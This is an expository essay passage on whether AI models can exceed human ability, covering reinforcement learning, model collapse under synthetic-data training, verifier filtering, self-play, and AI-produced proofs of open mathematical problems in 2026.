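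This is the clearest evidence that a model can learn to solve problems it previously couldn't, but the teacher's solutions make it unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed. Yue and colleagues already accept that imitating a stronger model extends what a model can do, and the main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. The model that Wen and colleagues trusted to judge AIME solutions got none of the 2024 AIME problems right on its first attempt in this study. The test settings, such as a limit on answer length, may have held the models back, and part of the gain may have come from learning to work within those settings.

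Ordinary reinforcement learning seems mostly to make a small model's existing abilities more reliable, often while removing some rare ones. It also lets the model solve some new problems, and more of them when developers focus training on problems near the limit of the model's ability.

### The base model's limit and the human limit

Surpassing the base model is different from surpassing people. A small model might learn to solve arithmetic problems that its base model never solved, and still be worse at arithmetic than most adults. Training could also produce a large model that outdoes every mathematician but shows no gain by Yue and colleagues' measure, if the base model already produced, very rarely, proofs that no mathematician had found.

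A model trained on human text could produce such proofs because a long argument combines many choices. Suppose a proof takes ten steps, and the base model picks the right step 40% of the time at each point because 40% of the mathematicians it learned from would. It completes the proof with probability 0.4^10, or about once in 9,500 attempts. Many people would take each step, but perhaps nobody has taken all ten in a row. A mathematician with the same odds who made one attempt a week would need about 180 years on average. If reinforcement learning raises the chance of the right step to 90%, the model completes the proof in 0.9^10 ≈ 35% of attempts.

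This would put the model well ahead of any one mathematician, though not necessarily ahead of the profession. A thousand mathematicians with the same odds, each making one new attempt a week, would need only about ten weeks. But few problems get that much attention, and a model can make thousands of attempts at a problem that hardly anybody is working on.

In the same example, the base model's limit depends heavily on the number of attempts. At k = 256, the base model has less than a 3% chance of finding the proof, so researchers would probably conclude that training had given the model a new ability. With 50,000 attempts, the base model would almost certainly find the proof, and they would conclude that training had added nothing. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would eventually contain a correct solution, and they chose values of k that are practical to run.

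A solution that appears once in thousands of attempts is useful only if something can pick it out. A proof checker can do this, so a base model with a checker and enough computing power might already outperform people on some problems. But someone who asks the model for a single answer would almost always get a wrong one. Making a rare success common is therefore a large practical improvement even if the ability isn't new, as it was for the chess models that beat their sources.

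The studies in this dispute mostly compare models with other models on problems whose answers people already know, so they can't show where the human limit lies or whether a model has passed it. Open problems are a more direct test, and reasoning models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had not. Guo and colleagues expect machines trained with reinforcement learning to surpass people at any task that a verifier can check. For tasks without a reliable check, such as writing, they relied on human-annotated examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

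## Training models on text that models wrote

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from its own answers after software scored them. Developers also pretrain models on synthetic data, meaning text written by other models, partly because human text is running short. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data…* cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that developers will run out of public human text, about 300 trillion tokens, between 2026 and 2032. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on roughly 400 billion synthetic tokens, and Nvidia has released a synthetic collection of about 10 trillion. If imitating people limits a model to human level, imitating another model's imitation of people might produce worse results, and a well-known 2024 experiment found that it can.

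### Copies of copies

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, further trained OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta with 125 million weights, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. This improved its perplexity on such articles from 115 to 34. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write 64 tokens to follow each block, producing an artificial collection as large as the original. They trained the next generation of the model on this collection, had it write another in the same way, and repeated the process up to generation 9.

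The text got worse over the generations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, generation 0 continued with a slightly muddled account of revival architecture. Generation 5 wrote a long list of languages, and generation 9 wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Most of the later text was more predictable than the original model's, but some was text the original model would never have written. Shumailov and colleagues call this decline model collapse. In the early stage, a model loses rare material, and in the late stage, its output has little in common with the original data.

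Measured performance fell less than these examples suggest. The paper describes the change as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of 20 to 28 points. The first reading fits better with a later review, which puts later generations' perplexity 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original articles into each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly, although those models also trained for twice as long.

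Chance alone can cause a collapse. Suppose someone draws 100 numbers from a bell curve and fits a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. They then draw 100 numbers from the new curve, fit another, and continue. The fitted variance measures the spread around the sample's own mean, and the sample lies a little closer to that mean than to the true one, so the estimate tends to be slightly low. On average, each round multiplies the variance by

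(n − 1)/n = 99/100 = 0.99

and after 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99^100 ≈ 37% of the original. A curve with that variance is only about 60% as wide.

Statisticians often correct the variance estimate by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance at its original value. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run, because each round multiplies the variance left by the previous one. If one round multiplies it by 1.5 and the next by 0.5, the average factor is 1, but only 75% of the original variance remains.

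Words can disappear in a similar way. A word that makes up 1% of a text has a 37% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 100 words, and a model that learns only from that sample can't recover it. Larger samples make this much slower. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that a bell curve takes roughly n rounds to collapse if each round uses n samples. They also show that a word which occurred λ times in the original data survives k rounds with a probability of at least

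1 − e^(−λ/k).

For a word that occurred 1,000 times, this guarantees a more than 99.99% chance of surviving 100 rounds. For a word that occurred 10 times, the guarantee is only 9.5%. Collapse therefore mainly threatens rare material. Expert knowledge is often rare, so a model could lose some of its most useful knowledge long before its ordinary prose got noticeably worse.

### Adding new data to the original data

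In the bell-curve example, each new sample replaces the previous one. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, point out that old web pages usually stay online when new ones appear. They trained a series of language models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, on 470 million tokens of very simple children's stories. Each model generated a new collection of stories, and the next model was trained from scratch on either that collection alone or all the collections so far, including the original.

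When new stories replaced old ones, the cross-entropy rose from one generation to the next. When they were an addition, it stayed the same or fell. The difference was not just that the second group had more to read, because models also got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers gave them an equally large collection of purely synthetic stories. (The "original" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment is about keeping the first collection and not about human authorship.)

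Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the result with a simple linear model. If new data replace old data, every round adds the same amount of error, so the error after n rounds is n times the error after one. If the data accumulate, the new batch in round i makes up only 1/i of the total and adds 1/i² as much error. The sum

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

never exceeds π²/6 ≈ 1.64, however many rounds there are. The results for images were less reassuring. The error of a model that generated faces still rose slowly when data accumulated, and the faces lost details such as glasses.

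Other researchers disagreed. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes that mixing in real data doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share of the data shrinks towards zero, and that larger models can suffer more than smaller ones. Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, an image model's error doubled within five generations and then levelled off. The researchers who trained it called this collapse because the error had risen at all, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

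Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic decline in practice, because developers keep their old data and filter what they add. They expect models to lose some rare material, but say it is unclear how much or how quickly. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation experiments, so this assessment comes from one side of the dispute, though anyone can check the conflicting definitions.

The latest theoretical work mostly supports the optimists. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) study a bell curve fitted to a growing pool of real and synthetic samples that nobody can tell apart, as on the web. If real samples make up a fixed share of each new batch, however small, the fitted curve eventually approaches the true one. But progress slows once more than half of each batch is synthetic, and its speed falls towards zero as the synthetic share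 nears 100%. Even if every new sample is synthetic, keeping 100 original samples in the pool holds the expected variance at 98% or more of its true value, compared with 37% after 100 rounds in which each new batch replaces the previous one.

Results from real pretraining are mixed and depend on the kind of synthetic text. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third web pages reworded by a model and two-thirds ordinary web pages reached the same cross-entropy five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training on reworded pages alone was no faster, and training on model-written textbooks alone was clearly worse. The researchers tested only one round of synthetic training, and they scored the models on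 predicting mostly human text, which may favour models trained on more of it.

Training on model-written text can improve scores on tasks. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a model with 600 million weights trained entirely on synthetic questions, reasoning and answers. It beat two models of the same design trained on Wikipedia or educational documents by 16 to 17 percentage points on multiple-choice tests, even after those two had some post-training. However, the synthetic text drew its facts from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, and its style of reasoning came indirectly from a much stronger model. The synthetic text put existing knowledge from people and the stronger model into a more useful form.

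### Training only on answers that pass a check

Keeping the original data prevents a decline but gives no particular reason to expect a model to outperform its sources. Filtering the generated text does give a reason. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 right. A new model that matches all 1,000 answers will also be right 10% of the time. If a verifier first removes the 900 wrong answers, the new model trains only on correct ones. The old model produced those 100 answers but didn't identify them as correct, so the verifier added information that the model lacked.

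Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, measured how much of this information a model can lack. They trained a model to calculate eigenvalues, a standard quantity in algebra, for five-by-five grids of numbers. When it took the likeliest token at each step, its answer was accurate to within 1% for 20.2% of the grids. When it produced 50 candidates for each grid, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of the grids, but the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate for only 19.2%. A low temperature, which had helped the chess models, would not have found the better answers here.

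A verifier can make mistakes and still help. Suppose it passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 100 of the 1,000 answers are right, it keeps 90 right ones and 90 wrong ones, so a model trained to match the accuracy of the kept answers is right half the time. If that model answers the questions again and the verifier checks the new answers, 90% of those it keeps are right. Another round raises this to about 99%.

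This assumes that the verifier's mistakes are random. Suppose instead that 10% of the answers are right, 30% give the same popular wrong answer, and the verifier accepts both but rejects everything else. A quarter of the kept answers are right, and this share stays the same in every later round because the verifier always accepts the popular mistake. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version for a simple statistical model. Repeated filtering moves the trained model towards whatever the verifier treats as correct, so early gains level off or reverse unless the verifier is unbiased.

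The early gains can be large. Yi and colleagues trained a small image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own images, using a verifier to remove the bad ones. By the end, its digits looked about as good as those of a model trained on 60,000 real images. Without the verifier, the digits degenerated. But a stronger model isn't always a better verifier. When Feng and colleagues trained Llama 2 on its own news summaries, it did worse with summaries selected by the newer Llama 3 than with those it had selected itself.

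### Thinking longer and training on the result

A model can sometimes improve its own training data by spending more time on it. The general method, which researchers call iterated distillation and amplification, works in a cycle.

1. The model spends far longer than usual on a problem, for instance by writing several solutions, comparing them and checking their steps.
2. Software keeps the best result and discards the dead ends.
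3. The model trains on that result until it can produce something similar quickly.
4. The improved model spends the same long time on harder problems, starting from a better first guess.

AlphaGo Zero did this when its network learned to match its search. For a language model, the benefit depends on what the extra time adds. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority of five independent attempts is right 68% of the time. If the model trains until a single attempt is right 68% of the time, the majority of five is then right 81% of the time. Another round of the same training raises the majority's accuracy to 95%.

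But if the model starts at 40%, the same procedure takes it to 32%, 19% and then 5%. Voting only strengthens whichever answer the model already gives most often, as it did for the chess players' moves. A model that instead checks its solutions by substituting them back into an equation can reject its most common answer when it is wrong and keep one that it rarely gives first. The cycle can therefore take the model beyond its initial answers if the long version includes a test that is more reliable than those answers.

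### Models that set their own problems

Filtering still needs problems, and people have usually written them. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a language model sets its own programming problems and solves them. Each problem involves a program, an input and an output. For example, a program might reverse a list and drop the first item, so the input 1, 2, 3 gives the output 2, 1. The model can turn these parts into three kinds of task.

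- Deduction: given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Abduction: given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- Induction: given several inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program.

Before accepting a task, the software runs the proposed program to confirm that it works, is safe and gives the same output each time. The model then attempts the task, and the software runs code again to check the answer. Training rewards the model for correct answers and for setting tasks that it can solve sometimes but not always. Such tasks give the model something like the well-matched opponent that AlphaGo Zero had.

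The model can also set problems harder than any it can solve. For example, it could write a program that multiplies two primes and ask which primes produced a given output, much like Yudkowsky's list of primes.

Absolute Zero requires a pretrained base model, which learned to program from human code and also writes the first tasks. "Zero data" means only that the training after pretraining uses no human problems or solutions. As with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the closest parallel in Go is AlphaGo Master.

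Cowsik and Dolev (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, try to remove this dependence as well. Two models start with random weights. One writes programs for a very simple theoretical computer that can in principle run any program, and the other learns to predict their output. Reinforcement learning teaches the first to produce sequences that the second can only just learn to predict. The researchers then test the second model on natural data that neither model has seen, to find out whether anything useful transfers. They describe the work as an initial proof of concept, and it is still far from producing a chatbot trained without human text.

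*Explorer-Zero* (2026) starts from a pretrained model and extends self-play to long tasks in simulated environments, including AppWorld, a set of imitation phone and computer apps. One model explores the apps, invents tasks that combine several operations, and records checkpoints that software can verify. A second model attempts the tasks and earns partial credit for the checkpoints it passes, so unlike R1-Zero, it can learn even when every attempt at a task fails.

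After this training on self-set problems, a model with 30 billion weights completed 59.67% of AppWorld's test tasks. The best earlier self-play method reached 51.93%. The new score was close to the 62.65% reached by reinforcement learning on tasks written by people. In AppWorld and two other environments, self-play followed by training on human tasks gave better results than training on human tasks alone. But people built the simulated apps, and the study didn't compare the models with people, so we can't tell from it whether the result was superhuman.

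No program can check tasks such as writing essays and research reports. *SCOPE* (2026) also uses self-play on these tasks, with a language model grading each response against criteria for that task. It reports gains that carried over to other open-ended tasks. If Yi and colleagues are right, though, this sort of training should eventually move a model towards whatever the grader scores highly, including responses it scores highly by mistake.

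### When there is nothing better to copy

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay by Tom Davidson, argues that training data can surpass the best human work, but will then become harder to improve. Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers could easily get from people. This might be an expert's step-by-step demonstration of an experiment, or a task in which a model must rebuild complex software made by experts.

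Below this level, developers can improve their data by filtering out bad text and hiring better experts. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Above this level, nobody can supply better examples, so models must construct them by thinking for a long time, which uses scarce computing power. Davidson still expects this to work because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. He says human experts already build reinforcement learning tasks that produce data above this level.

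Davidson expects a slowdown when models pass this level, but thinks progress could still accelerate afterwards. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each now takes 50% longer. They would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so the total rises from 21 to 31.5 months, but each improvement still takes half as long as the one before. Davidson adds that data has already been approaching the ceiling in many areas, so if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

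This argument depends on the extra difficulty staying about the same at every step. That seems reasonable for formal proofs, since a proof checker works in the same way however clever the proof is. It is less certain when people have to judge the work, because they may find it harder to tell good work from better work as both move beyond what they could do themselves. The delay would then grow with each step and could cancel the acceleration. (Davidson treats skills that are missing from the data as a separate problem.)

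Building the tasks also takes expertise. Peter McIntyre, whose company makes reinforcement learning tasks for several leading AI developers, says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that a shortage of human experts severely limits this work. Recordings of experts doing their jobs are too unstructured for current methods to use directly, and he warns that developers who go too fast will "just produce slop". For now, human experts have to design much of the data that might help models surpass them.

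### Sutton and Javed's objection

In their interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". The Next Web quotes Sutton as saying that nobody can make synthetic data "for other people's minds", and that any simulation is "microscopic" compared with an infinitely complex world. He also objects that somebody has to decide which data to generate, which brings back the reliance on human judgement that he criticised in *The Bitter Lesson*.

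In systems like Absolute Zero, the model chooses its own problems, which partly answers the point about human judgement. People still choose the programming language and the three kinds of task, much as DeepMind supplied AlphaGo Zero with the rules of Go.

The objection about simulation is stronger when the task involves people or the physical world. A model could write 10,000 conversations with imaginary customers, but if it has wrongly learned that customers prefer short answers, the imaginary customers will prefer them too. Training on more of these conversations would only reinforce the mistake, and so would using a filter with the same bias. Sceptics quoted by Transformer call this a catch-22, since models can't write realistic data about messy situations until they have learned from real data about them.

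The Next Web notes that Sutton's objection is weakest in mathematics and programming, because running a program or checking a proof gives the actual answer rather than a simulation of it. Developers have used synthetic data especially heavily in these fields.

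## Open mathematical problems solved by language models

Programs can check many mathematical answers, which makes mathematics well suited both to synthetic data and to testing the imitation ceiling. Nobody has solved an open problem, so the training text can't contain its answer, and a model that solves one has done something that none of the people it learned from managed. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reported that no single AI result was a "world-beating breakthrough", although some matched discoveries in professional journals. By early December, AI had settled several of the most famous questions in mathematics.

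### Programs that a model proposes and an evaluator scores

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve was an early success of this kind. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes the system as a loop of four steps.

1. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that gives any candidate program a score.
2. The software picks earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt along with their scores.
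3. Versions of Google's Gemini language model propose changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new programs, and the best ones enter the database and seed the next round.

The best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two four-by-four matrices the usual way takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply two-by-two matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A four-by-four matrix can be treated as a two-by-two matrix of blocks, so using Strassen's method both for the blocks and within them takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers, according to its paper the first improvement for this case in 56 years. The new method also works on blocks, so the percentage reduction grows with the size of the matrices. For matrices with 4^10 rows (about a million),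 it needs (48/49)^10 ≈ 81% as many multiplications as Strassen's. Anyone can check the method by expanding its formulas.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. In one of these, it fitted 593 spheres around a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record.

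The best published result is a demanding standard for comparison. But people chose the problems and wrote the evaluators, and the method needs a score that can rise gradually, such as the number of spheres. Most theorems don't offer such a score, because a partial proof usually doesn't establish anything. The results of 2026 came mostly from reasoning models, which can write out a whole argument and which developers train with reinforcement learning, much as DeepSeek trained R1.

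### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. A finer grid gives more. In the unit grid, each point away from the edges has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances, giving about 8n pairs.

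The number 65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and both primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of neighbours, so 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 gives 32. However, the primes keep getting larger, and the circle soon outgrows the grid. The best that Erdős could get this way was

n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent creeps down towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that the exponent always tends to 1. The best upper limit that anyone has proved, from 1984, is n^(4/3) times a constant.

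In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The proof shows that, for some fixed ε greater than zero and infinitely many n, n points can be arranged in the plane so that at least n^(1+ε) pairs are exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians checked the proof and published a simplified version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

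Erdős's grid consists of the Gaussian integers, which are the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. In this system, 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing one factor by the other gives

(2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5,

which lies exactly one unit from zero. Larger number systems can split a single prime into many such pairs of factors. Choosing a factor from each pair produces a great many numbers of length 1. The model's construction uses this as follows.

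1. Take a number system in which each number has f positions in the plane at once (a Gaussian integer has one), and allow fractions with some fixed denominator.
2. Find the numbers that lie one unit from zero in all f positions.
3. Collect every number whose f positions all lie within a distance R of a chosen centre. Adding a number from step 2 to one that lies within R − 1 of the centre gives another number in the collection.
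4. Plot only the first position of each number. The two numbers in every such pair are then exactly one unit apart.

Both the points and the pairs multiply as f grows. If the collection has n = 100^f points and 200^f pairs, the number of pairs is about n^1.15, because ln 200/ln 100 ≈ 1.15. The exponent stays the same however large f gets, which Erdős had thought impossible.

But the numbers in larger systems are usually more thinly spread, which would cancel the gain. The model avoided this by using infinite class field towers, which are sequences of ever larger number systems whose spread stays within a fixed limit. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in the 1960s that such towers exist. Alon and colleagues trace other parts of the argument to work by Ellenberg and Venkatesh and by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna.

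The real gain is far smaller than in the example. The simplified proof gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10^−38, and Will Sawin, one of the nine, soon raised this to 1.014. For a trillion points, n^1.014 is about 1.5 trillion, while a well-chosen square grid has more than 200 trillion pairs. The new bound overtakes the grid only for much larger n, but the conjecture was about what happens as n grows without limit.

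### What the model and the mathematicians contributed

OpenAI says the model was general-purpose, and that the company had not trained it specifically for mathematics or given it a system for searching through proof strategies. OpenAI also says it didn't target this problem, which was one of a collection of Erdős problems in an evaluation. Alon and colleagues report that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot", and that people then improved the exposition with the help of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. OpenAI published an abridged version of the model's reasoning but not the details of its training, so outsiders can't check how general the training was.

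A second system provides some support. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), researchers gave the same problem to a team of agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access. The agents passed partial results and failed attempts from one round of exploration to the next, and after 15 rounds they had a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's proof. The researchers already knew that the conjecture was false when they chose it, so this was a weaker test than the original.

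Noga Alon writes that it would be fair to say every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, thinks they missed the answer because finding it required several unlikely things of one person: to spend a lot of time on the conjecture, seriously try to disprove it even though Erdős believed it, persist with other number systems, and know the relevant number theory.

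Sawin explains that persisting would have felt pointless. The natural way to generalise the grid is to choose one larger number system and take more and more points from it, but every choice of system gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so there is no obvious reason to try a sequence of systems. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using varying number systems, but had kept their size limited. He had considered letting the size grow, which he calls "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

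Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if someone had assembled the same experts a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent on the model's proof. By the comparisons used so far, the model outdid every individual who had worked on the problem, but perhaps not the whole profession working together. Wood adds that nobody had any particular reason to assemble such a group, and that the success doesn't show how often AI has produced a wrong proof.

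### The Jacobian conjecture and the fluid equations

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, reported that the company's Fable model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Fortune (2026) described the finding as part of a series of results that had grown rapidly since mid-2025, when models first solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

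The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a polynomial inverse, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. The 1939 conjecture held that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever this determinant is a nonzero constant.

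*GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) lists Alpöge's result as an explicit map in three dimensions. The map also refutes the conjecture in every higher dimension, because one can add variables that it leaves unchanged, but it doesn't settle the two-variable case. One can check a counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding two different inputs with the same output. Fields Medalist Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

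Many of the year's early successes were counterexamples, which need only one object that breaks a rule, while a proof must cover every case. A claimed counterexample can still be invalid. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* mentions an AI disproof of the Connes rigidity conjecture that reportedly failed because the system used a kind of group the conjecture excludes.

In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each (De Toffoli and Duede, *After Math*, 2026). The problem is whether a smooth fluid flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's proof shows that the speed can become infinite in a finite time when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid, which the official statement of the problem allows. The computing cost millions of dollars, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open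 problem may have fallen to AI* (2026).

It is harder to tell how much of this work people did. On the day of the announcement, Tao (2026) described a related result by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They had extended an approach by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which builds a solution by repeatedly adding small, rapid ripples that the slower parts of the flow amplify. The earlier work needed a force that was not fully smooth, and AI contributed significantly to removing this restriction. Alpöge and Buckmaster spent weeks rewriting the arguments. They also had a formal proof in Lean.

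Alpöge and Buckmaster then found a breakdown without any outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says that they produced their Navier–Stokes proof with heavy use of AI and checked it in Lean, and that it follows one of the routes mathematicians had expected to work. They constructed an approximate solution numerically and then proved that an exact one lies nearby.

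### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where the extended function equals zero have a real part between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the real part is always exactly 1/2.

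The zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 4 × 10^97 primes below 10^100. If the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of this number has an error on the scale of 10^50. A zero with a real part of 0.9 would allow errors on the scale of 10^90. Until 2026, mathematicians couldn't rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1.

*Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how a member of Anthropic's staff told an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model, to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have a real part of 1/2. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of these zeros have a real part of 1/2, where the previous record was 41.6%. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians studied the proof, two outside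 experts examined it, and Claude also wrote a version that a computer could verify. Anthropic didn't expect the same techniques to prove the full hypothesis.

On October 6 OpenAI released 377 results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis says that the real part of every zero is at most some fixed number below 1. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł says that the vast majority of the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker form. The proof relied partly on techniques that Radziwiłł and fellow number theorist Alexander Dunn had pioneered. They and others then worked through the proof to understand it.

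Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20 that he had worked on with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, says is probably more Lean code than humans have written in total. Tao describes it as a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the same claim to a wider family of functions.

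*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, certified the proof of the original hypothesis a day later. Volunteers had checked four things.

- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
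- The theorem at the end of the code is that statement. Two separate comparison tools confirmed this.
- Every step is valid. Several independent proof checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with their own mathematical proof that they can't accept a false one.

The checkers verified the steps, so people didn't have to read the 17 million lines and only had to make sure that the statement was right. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof by a human author, Alessandro Masullo. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models reported problems in Masullo's proof within hours.

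Alpöge's contribution seems to have been substantial. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* says that this result, unlike other recent ones, appears to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. According to Torres, Quanta drew a contrast between Alpöge's months of work with Claude and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. But Alpöge writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and TechSpot reports that he is still trying to absorb the mathematics in the proof. Claude's version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it unreadable. The proof is therefore best described as superhuman work by a person and a model together, with the model going well beyond what the person understood.

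Proving a theorem is also different from explaining it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician known for his work with Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The model has not yet matched a good human author at explanation.

### A five-page counterexample about infinite spaces

A far shorter result, in December, concerned the invariant subspace problem. The problem is about linear operators, which in finite dimensions are the transformations that matrices describe. In a complex space of finite dimension greater than one, every linear operator sends some line through the origin into itself. For example, rotating the plane by 90 degrees moves every ordinary line through the origin, but it keeps some lines in place once complex coordinates are allowed.

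The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded operator on a separable infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a setting physicists use for quantum mechanics, sends some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the single point zero. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), a post on the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that Anthropic published a five-page paper on December 2 showing that the answer is no. An internal model found the argument and constructed an operator with no such subspace. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. The paper names Claude as its author.

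This result is useful evidence that models can solve open problems without writing more pages than any person could. Specialists had been looking for an answer for decades, and the construction is only five pages long, which one mathematician could easily have written at any time in that period.

### Research problems with known answers

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, gives a better idea of how reliably models solve difficult problems than famous successes do, since nobody counts the failures behind those successes. Mathematicians write its problems and know the answers, so a program can mark them, and its hardest problems, called Tier 4, are research-level. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised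 version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that its problems could no longer distinguish the strongest models.

These problems have human solutions, so the score can't show that a model has surpassed everyone. It does show breadth, since a single model solved nearly all of the problems, while a specialist who wrote one of them might struggle with those from a different field. The benchmark also makes it hard to dismiss the famous proofs as lucky results from an unreliable system, although questions with a definite answer are an easier test than open-ended research.

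### Whether models only recombine human ideas

The proofs are strong evidence against the claim that a model trained on human text can't go beyond what people know. Silver and Sutton had listed new theorems among the things that lie outside human data, and models have now proved many. People who think human data limits models can still make the weaker claim that models only recombine human ideas.

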